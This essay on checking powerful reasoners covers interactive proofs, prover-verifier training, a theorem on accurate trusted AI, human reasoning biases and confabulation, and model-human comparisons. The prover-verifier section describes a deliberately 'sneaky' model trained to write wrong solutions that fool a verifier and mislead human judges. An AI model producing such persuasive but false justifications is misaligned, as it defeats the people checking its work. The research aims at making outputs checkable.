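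Here the answer comes with a short piece of evidence. Some true claims don't seem to have one, and for these computer scientists in the 1980s devised *interactive proofs*, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that she has no reason to trust. The classic example, from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are the same is easy, because the prover can just supply the relabelling. Proving that they *differ* looks much harder, since 30 dots allow about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> relabellings and the checker would have to be sure that none of them works. Instead, she can play a guessing game:

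1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. She compares the reply with her coin.

If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover is right every time, because the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It passes each round with probability 1/2 and all *k* rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

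The checker ends up very confident and learns nothing about *where* the graphs differ. In fact she knows the correct reply to each of her questions before she asks it, so the only thing the replies can tell her is that the prover is able to give them. (For most graphs of this size, ordinary software could settle the question quickly. The example matters because of what the checker can do without such software.)

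Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved a theorem in 1990 that shows how far the method extends. The theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a powerful prover can establish to an efficient checker through this sort of questioning. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. One such problem is deciding who can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. A large board has far too many possible lines of play to examine, and a complete winning strategy may be too long to write down. By questioning the prover, a checker can still become almost certain that one player can force a win.

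The method translates the claim into statements about polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and in general two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. So if the prover lies about a polynomial, checking one point picked at random from a large range will almost certainly expose the lie. As with the graphs, the checker gains no insight, because she is left with only a list of numbers that agree, which would not help her play Hex better.

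The theorem has strong assumptions. The claim needs an exact formal statement, which "this treatment is best for this patient" doesn't have. The checker has to carry out every step correctly and choose her questions in a way the prover can't predict. The theorem allows for a dishonest prover, but an honest one needs enormous computing power, possibly much more than it took to reach the answer. A program that judges Hex positions very well but hasn't solved the game couldn't serve as the prover. Much of what people would like to check in AI systems is skilled judgement of this kind.

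### When the checker makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop the assumption that the checker is perfect. In their model, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough passed checks. She checks the claim or the argument for it without seeing how the model produced either. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a limit chosen in advance, whatever the model's strategy. This guarantee requires reliable figures for how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake.

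A true claim can be wrongly rejected. Its guaranteed chance of acceptance is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If the model always answers well and the person gets each check right 95% of the time, that guarantee is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, over 20 rounds of something like the graph game. With five rounds it is 77%, but a false claim then has a 3% chance of being accepted. Reaching the one-in-a-million figure while still reliably accepting true claims therefore requires a checker who almost never makes a mistake.

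Smaller and easier checks would help. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five randomised checks of a matrix product (a large table of sums) meet their targets, while calculating the full product with the same total effort does not. They assume the mental effort each task takes, and their experiments used a second language model in place of the human checker. Even then, the answers the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

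Another of their examples shows that how well random checks work depends heavily on how the question is designed. An organiser is checking a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements and violates exactly one. A randomly chosen check will find the conflict 1% of the time. She would need 459 checks, picking afresh each time, to have a 99% chance of finding it, but only 100 to go through the whole list. Spot checks save work only when an error shows up in many places. The graph game was designed so that any false claim fails half the time, but an ordinary argument about a diagnosis or a budget may have only one bad premise among many good ones.

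### Training models to be checkable

A model can be trained to write answers that a weaker reader is able to check. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct did well with solutions the model wrote before this training. They did noticeably worse, and took longer, with solutions it wrote afterwards.

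The remedy was a game between a large model and a small one. The small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The human judges, who had taken no part in the training, became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions, and eventually did as well as they had with the original model. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study with admitted design flaws.

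The helpful model was more accurate than the original but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% accuracy for the helpful model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The game worked with verifiers at roughly a thousandth of the large model's scale, but at a ten-thousandth the training became unstable and the solutions hard to read. Poor settings may have been the cause, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that checking could become fundamentally impossible if the verifier is too weak. The training also relied on problems with known answers, which people lack when a machine can solve problems they cannot.

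Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the same final answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got 22.3%. These are low scores from a small, old model, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because, unlike today's reasoning models, it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

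Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because its final answer matches the solver's in 99.8% of cases. But the translator can use any argument that supports that answer, so people get a justification rather than a report of what produced it. When the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps the solver's answer argues for a false conclusion, and catching the error depends on the verifier's ability to reject that argument.

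A related approach fixes the verifier in advance. In *Self-Proving Models* (2025), as Zhang and colleagues describe it, Amit and colleagues train a model to prove its answers to a hand-specified procedure that queries it about each one. The procedure should accept no false answer from any prover, though the model may still fail to prove some true ones. This is much closer to a real interactive proof, but it requires a task for which someone can write such a procedure.

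Without any such training, it is unclear whether better models are harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer opening parts of each model's chain of thought and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th in how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the top three for accuracy, came first. Across the 12 models, there was a weak tendency for more accurate models to help less (a correlation of −0.39). Magistral-Small came last even though its chains of thought were among the shortest. The readers were again small models, and a step that a small model can't fill in may be obvious to a person, or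 the reverse.

### A theorem about accuracy and trust

All of this concerns a weak checker facing a strong prover. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that under certain conditions there are problems that the weaker party can solve and the stronger one can't. They show that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- *Accuracy*: the system never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
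- *Trust*: some group of people assume that the system is accurate, for whatever reason.
- *Human-level reasoning*: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts ideas from Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Take a system *A* whose task is to decide whether computer programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they eventually stop. Assume for simplicity that *A* itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now write a program *G* that submits its own code to *A* (programs can do this by a standard trick). If *A* answers "well-behaved", *G* runs forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once. The argument then goes:

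1. Suppose *A* answers that *G* is well-behaved. Then *G* runs forever, so the answer is false.
2. *A* is accurate and never gives a false answer, so it doesn't give this one.
3. *A* must therefore give some other answer, and *G* stops.
4. So *G* is well-behaved, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove it by steps 1 to 3.
5. *A* can never answer that *G* is well-behaved, so it fails to solve a problem that a person has solved.

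A fuller version of the proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes never finish. More processing capacity doesn't remove the obstacle. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any time limit *T*, a person can prove in a few lines that a certain program won't stop within *T*, but *A* has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost as long as *T*. Building an improved system that handles *G* doesn't help either, because somebody can write a new program that calls the improved system.

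The person's advantage in step 4 comes entirely from her trust. *A* could go through the same reasoning and report that *if* it is accurate, *G* stops. It can't say outright that *G* stops, because *G* is built to make that verdict false. If her trust were misplaced, her proof might be worthless. The same trick works on people. A program could wait until noon for Alice's opinion, run forever if she has written "this program stops", and otherwise stop. Alice can't write the sentence truthfully, but her colleagues can see that the program will stop if she is always truthful, and so could *A*. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's work that human minds surpass any machine, and their critics replied that people can't be certain their reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan claim less than Lucas and Penrose did, and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

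The strict definitions limit what the theorem implies for real systems. Every current language model makes false claims, so none is accurate in this sense, and a sensible user doesn't assume that one is. Panigrahy and Sharan also have a version for systems that give probabilities, which may be wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, the system must always abstain on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99. But this version covers only systems whose probabilities are that good for *every* program, including programs written to trip them up. It doesn't cover a system whose probabilities are good on average over the software that people actually write. The definition of human-level reasoning is just as strict, because one contrived failure disqualifies a system that outdoes people at everything else.

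The theorem applies most directly to an AI system that people treat as infallible when it certifies software, especially software that consults the same system. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such self-reference may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities. For most other uses, the more likely problem is that the system is wrong about something ordinary and nobody has an easy way to check.

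## Experiments on human bias and on how people explain their own decisions

People who want human-like reasoning from a machine often seem to picture someone who follows an argument correctly and can say afterwards why she made a decision. Psychologists have tested both abilities for decades and found that people are less reliable at them than they think, though how much less depends a good deal on how the experimenter puts the question.

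### Accepting an argument because its conclusion is true

If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes (the cheap ones) are not addictive, which sounds false. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, since heroin isn't a cigarette, but both premises could hold in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

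Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave arguments of this kind, called syllogisms, to 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in three experiments. Most of the students read the premises inside a short passage written like a news article, for instance about police dogs. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Half of the conclusions followed, and half of each kind were believable. The percentages below are of students who accepted the conclusion, and the average is weighted by the size of each experiment.

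| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Logic clearly affected the answers, because students accepted far more of the unbelievable conclusions when the conclusions were valid. But they also accepted 71% of the invalid conclusions that they believed. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

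Evans and colleagues tested several other explanations for the bias. The passages might have distracted people from the premises, so in the second experiment one group saw only the premises. Having to explain their answers might have changed how people answered, so another group explained nothing. The pattern was much the same in every group. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained.

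The third experiment also suggests, though from a small sample, that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than some people being logical and others not. Each student judged two arguments that were valid but unbelievable. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the bias again among 157 people, who were slower as well as less accurate when logic and belief disagreed.

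Belief bias is an error by the standard of logical validity, which students were told to apply. Outside the laboratory, it often makes sense to distrust an argument with an absurd conclusion, because a valid argument can reach a false conclusion only if at least one of its premises is false. But this doesn't justify accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Some addictive things aren't cigarettes, but that doesn't make an argument for that conclusion valid.

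### Linda and the hundred women

The best-known error in judging probability comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller.

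That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols,

*p*(*A* and *B*) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*B* | *A*) ≤ *p*(*A*)

If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist if she is one, she has a 4.5% chance of being both. Adding a detail makes the story less probable, even though it makes it more convincing. Judging the more detailed story to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

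Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that people reason badly about the probability of a single event but much better about counts, which are closer to everyday experience. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people to imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description and to say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error rate was 22%, compared with 91% for the usual wording. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a similar effect. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. That fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group.

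Counts help with harder problems too. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the other 990 also test positive. Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having it. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solved such problems 46% of the time when given counts and 16% of the time when given the same facts as probabilities. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the figures at 24% and 4%. By that estimate, people are several times more likely to solve these problems when given counts, but they still get about three-quarters of them wrong.

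Another defence of the people who fail the Linda problem is that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech. Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would rather bet on, which leaves less room for that reading, and 56% still bet on the feminist bank teller. In 2001, Kahneman ran a joint study with Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as referee. People sometimes made the error even when asked for counts, depending on the exact wording and the other items in the list.

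People's error rates depend on how a question is asked, so there is no single human rate for a machine to match. A system that got the Linda problem wrong 22% of the time would err about as often as people asked one way and much less often than people asked another way.

### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

Researchers have also tested whether people know how they reach their conclusions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes involved.

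In a famous study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

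In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they were later asked to name a detergent, having learned that pair made them more likely to say Tide. Across eight cues, learning the related pairs doubled the share of answers the pairs were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students explained that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had.

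People also report influences that weren't there. In one experiment, 90 students watched a documentary, and some of them heard a power saw in the hall outside. Of those who heard it, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than anyone else's.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what. People expect the noise of a power saw to spoil a film, but they don't expect stockings to seem better because they are on the right. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. The researchers cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies, which had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it increased the impact. Students who had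 read the shortened version gave very similar answers when they guessed what effect the description would have had. Because the guesses matched the reports so closely, such reports may not draw on anything that only the person giving them could know.

On this view, people often explain their own decisions correctly, but they do so by inferring a likely cause, as an observer would. A driver who says she braked because a child ran into the road is surely right, but anyone watching from the pavement could have given the same explanation.

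Nisbett and Wilson list several problems with their own studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that position mattered because they didn't want to look silly. And if a cue raises the share of people who say Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. For them, a reason like "my mother uses it" could be true.

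### Did the interviewers ask about the right thing?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the stockings study asked shoppers about position, which may not have driven their choice. Shoppers may have gone through the pairs from left to right, taking the next pair if it was as good as the last. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would have led them to the right-hand end. Position itself would then not have influenced them, and shoppers who denied its influence would have been telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the result.

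*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same study, makes a related distinction between the process of deciding and whatever caused that process to go as it did. On this account, a person could be expected to observe only the process in herself. That seems a fair objection to the interviewers' question, but it is a weaker defense of the answers shoppers volunteered, since they said they had picked the better pair when no pair was better.

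Researchers disagree about how far the objection applies beyond the stocking experiment. Shanks and Newell say in *Authors' Response* that they are challenging the common belief that unconscious influences *often* bias decisions, which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence of an unconscious influence is only as good as the test of what people were aware of, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the existing evidence. They also argue that the mind's organisation makes it likely that people will sometimes know something without being able to report it.

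### Defending a choice one didn't make

In most of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the influence appears only in group averages, so the studies cannot show that a particular person's stated reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

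People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including later signs, such as remarks in an interview afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. People noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but how similar the two faces were made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

The reasons people gave after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones they gave for their real choices. Some could only have been invented on the spot, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one and said he liked her dark hair. Others seem to have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to be linked to either face.

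Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got a similar result with jam and tea. After people tasted two jams and chose one, the researchers switched the contents of the jars and asked them to taste their choice again and explain it. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

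People can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything, and concluded that people detect the swap but are reluctant to say so. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which also suggests that manners, or trust in the experimenter, affect whether people report a swap.

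Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's reasons, so someone who notices the swap and politely plays along isn't confabulating. But pupils can widen without the person becoming aware of anything, so the measurement doesn't settle whether people consciously noticed. In the online experiment *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people were told to look out for swaps and still accepted some of them, which politeness can't easily explain. Probably some of the original 120 people confabulated and others were being tactful, but nobody knows the proportions.

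### Reasons made for an audience

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. This may explain why people report the causes of their decisions badly, since the reasons they give would serve mainly to persuade. A person asked why she chose a jam would be making a case for it, which she could put together as easily after the decision as before.

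The theory predicts that someone thinking alone will look mostly for support for what she already believes, and will settle for weak support because nobody is there to object. She should be much more critical of other people's arguments, since a bad one could mislead her. People who disagree but want the right answer more than they want to win should therefore reason better together than apart. A group that agrees from the start has no such advantage and may just become more confident.

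In a well-known card puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved it alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9% chance of finding the answer, and anyone who found it always convinced the rest, only 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would succeed. Discussion therefore seems to have led some groups to the correct answer when no member would have found it alone.

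Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, Johansson and Hall, tested the other prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), with a version of the switching trick. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, one of which was actually their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

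The evolutionary part of the theory is much harder to test than these predictions. People might also go easy on their own arguments just because checking them takes effort, and groups might do better because more people look at the problem. Whatever reasoning evolved for, the experiments give a reason to show explanations to someone who is willing to disagree with them.

### Believing that one understands a judge

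People may also overrate what they learn from a human explanation. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, and suggests that one cause is an illusion of understanding other humans.

To look for the illusion, they had about 1,200 American online workers rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a decision-maker works. Each worker considered one of three decisions, with 400 workers per decision, and the decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm. Half the workers gave their rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

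| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge or algorithm assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A recruiter or algorithm assesses video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A radiologist or algorithm looks for disease in a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

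Before explaining anything, people felt they understood the human much better, by roughly 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. Trying to explain lowered their ratings of both, but it lowered the human's far more, by 2.1 points for the judge against 0.9 for the algorithm. The difference between the drops is a small statistical effect by comparison, accounting for about 2 to 3% of the variation in ratings that the other factors didn't explain.

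Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and project this onto another human more readily than onto an algorithm. They tested this with two further groups of 400. In one experiment, they told some people that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Being told that it is easy increased the illusion about the judge by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed the illusion about the algorithm. People's sense of how they would decide also correlated more closely with their sense of how a judge decides (0.76) than with their sense of how an algorithm does (0.48).

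In the other experiment, some people first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. For the radiologist, the drop in understanding after explaining was 1.06 points without this exercise and 0.36 points with it. For the algorithm, the exercise made no reliable difference.

These experiments measure illusion by loss of confidence, not by whether anyone's explanation was accurate. Some of what people think they know about a judge could be true, since they share a language, a society and many motives with her. Even after trying to explain both, participants remained clearly more confident that they understood the recruiter than the algorithm. They also had no information about how the recruiter or the algorithm worked, and a good explanation might change the result in either direction.

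*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) suggests another reason to trust a judge who explains little, since she had to succeed in a long and competitive career to get the job. People could come to trust an algorithm in the same way if there were evidence of its good record. Why people ask for less explanation from either is a separate question from whether they should.

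### When there is a reason to report

Most of these experiments ask people to explain choices they had no good reason to make. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks points out that identical stockings give a shopper no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason she gives will be wrong. The commentator argues that testing self-knowledge this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. People might report their reasons quite accurately when they have some. To check this, a researcher would need to know someone's real reason independently, and it is much easier to design a study in which there isn't one.

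The syllogism experiments give some indirect evidence that what people say carries information about how they reason. Many of the students thought aloud, and Evans and colleagues recorded the order in which they mentioned things. When an argument was valid but unbelievable, students who talked only about the conclusion went with their beliefs 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who started from the premises and went on to the conclusion. Evans and colleagues still think that some of what the students said was rationalisation. Speaking during the task may have made their reports more informative than those of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who explained themselves afterwards.

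A reason that didn't produce a decision can still justify it, just as carrying the one can justify the answer 95 to a sum that was worked out another way. But if a patient suspects that a doctor sent him home partly because of his accent, the doctor's sincere denial is weak evidence, because she may not know whether it influenced her. Comparing how she treats patients who differ only in their accents would be more informative. Nisbett and Wilson used much the same method to find influences that their subjects couldn't report.

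## Experiments that compare language models with people

Psychologists can give language models the same problems they give people and compare the errors. If people make errors because their processing capacity is limited, models with more capacity should make fewer of them. But if models pick up people's habits from their writing, stronger models might make more of these errors, because they have learned more thoroughly from that writing. Experiments support both expectations, for different tasks and at different stages of the models' development.

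### Errors that appeared and then vanished

In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on syllogisms, simpler inferences and versions of the card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. The models did better when the logical answer was also the believable one, much like people with belief bias. Researchers call this a *content effect* because the subject of an argument affects the answer even though only its form should matter.

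In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) compared ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, with 455 people on a related kind of error. They wrote 150 new versions of problems from the cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it took to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but the obvious answer is 30.

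| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The small early models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". GPT-3-davinci-003 understood enough to fall into the trap, and did so much more often than people, while ChatGPT-4 never did. The pattern was similar for fifty questions with a false assumption, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" (it was Noah who had the Ark). GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 answered correctly 88% of the time.

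Written working explains part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of correct answers rose from 5% to 28%. But when they told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, its score fell only from 95% to 88%. They compare this to the trained intuition of someone who has met many similar problems. GPT-3-davinci-003 could acquire something like this quickly, as its accuracy on problems of the bat type rose from 12% to 92% after seven solved examples. However, subtracting one from the total solves every problem of that type, so the model may have learned only that rule and nothing about doubling.

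These models are now old, but newer ones still share some human weaknesses. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) reports tests of models such as GPT-5 with nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options, for example by preselecting one of them. More reasoning made the strongest models harder to nudge, but only about as hard as people, who are still fairly easy to nudge. With a preselected option, GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. This fits the resource-rational account, on which accepting a default is a sensible way to save effort if defaults are usually good. The models may also have just learned from human writing that people tend to accept defaults.

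In *Mind your step (by step)* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested language models on six tasks that psychologists had found people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. Writing out steps also hurt the models on three of them: learning an artificial grammar from examples, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. On the grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored up to 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o without written reasoning. Results on the other three tasks were mixed. One was choosing an apartment after reading many facts about each option, which strains a person's working memory but not a model's. This suggests that deliberation hurts both people and models only when the cause of the harm applies to both, as it may when a pattern is hard to put into words.

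### When better prediction means a worse match

Researchers who study reading can compare people and models at every word. People read a word faster when they could have predicted it, and the time they take rises roughly in line with a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(word | the words before it)

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the lower the probability, the higher the word's surprisal. If the model's predictions resemble a reader's, its surprisal should show where she slows down. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who doesn't know the answer might give "Tupelo" a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits. A model that has memorised the fact might give it a 90% chance, or about 0.15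 bits, and would wrongly predict that she won't slow down.

Up to about 2021, language models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better. Studies since then have found the opposite. Oh and Linzen show both trends across a wide range of models. As prediction improves, the match to people first gets better and then steadily worse. They used two collections of human data. In one, people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article, and in the other, a camera tracked their eyes as they read newspaper editorials. In 2023, Oh and William Schuler found that the match was best after about two billion tokens of training. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, or 7,500 times that number.

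Oh and Linzen name three causes, including the amount of training text and long-term memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, far fewer than models are trained on. Models can also reproduce a passage word for word after a handful of exposures, whereas people forget most of what they read. Consistent with this, proper names are much more predictable to models than to people, and the difference is greater for larger models.

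The third cause is short-term memory. A model has access to every earlier word in the text, so it can predict the return of a minor character hundreds of pages into a novel. Readers of "The old man the boat" usually take "man" as a noun and have to start again, but models predict that readers will have only slight difficulty, perhaps because the models can keep several readings open at once. People also accept "The keys on the table is rusty" more often than models do.

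Oh and Linzen propose building models with memories more like a person's. Researchers could train models on 100 million words or fewer, as teams already do in the yearly BabyLM Challenge competition, or make them unlearn facts that most readers don't know. They could also change the training so that a model that predicts "Tupelo" assigns some probability to other cities. They could weaken a model's short-term memory by making earlier words fade, or by using networks that have to compress everything they have read into a fixed amount of space. Oh and Linzen also want new experiments that record what each reader knows and how much of a text they remember.

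Several studies have found that limiting a model's access to earlier words improves its predictions of human reading times. In a 2025 experiment by Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron, however, models with a human-like fading memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their own explanation preliminary, and most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

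Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence for Griffiths's view that removing human limits removes human features. The same models became less human-like as they got better at the task, and researchers can sometimes reverse the effect by reducing the models' capacity. But this evidence is about predicting words in reading, and models that do this very differently from people could still resemble them when solving problems.

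### Problems that take both of them longer

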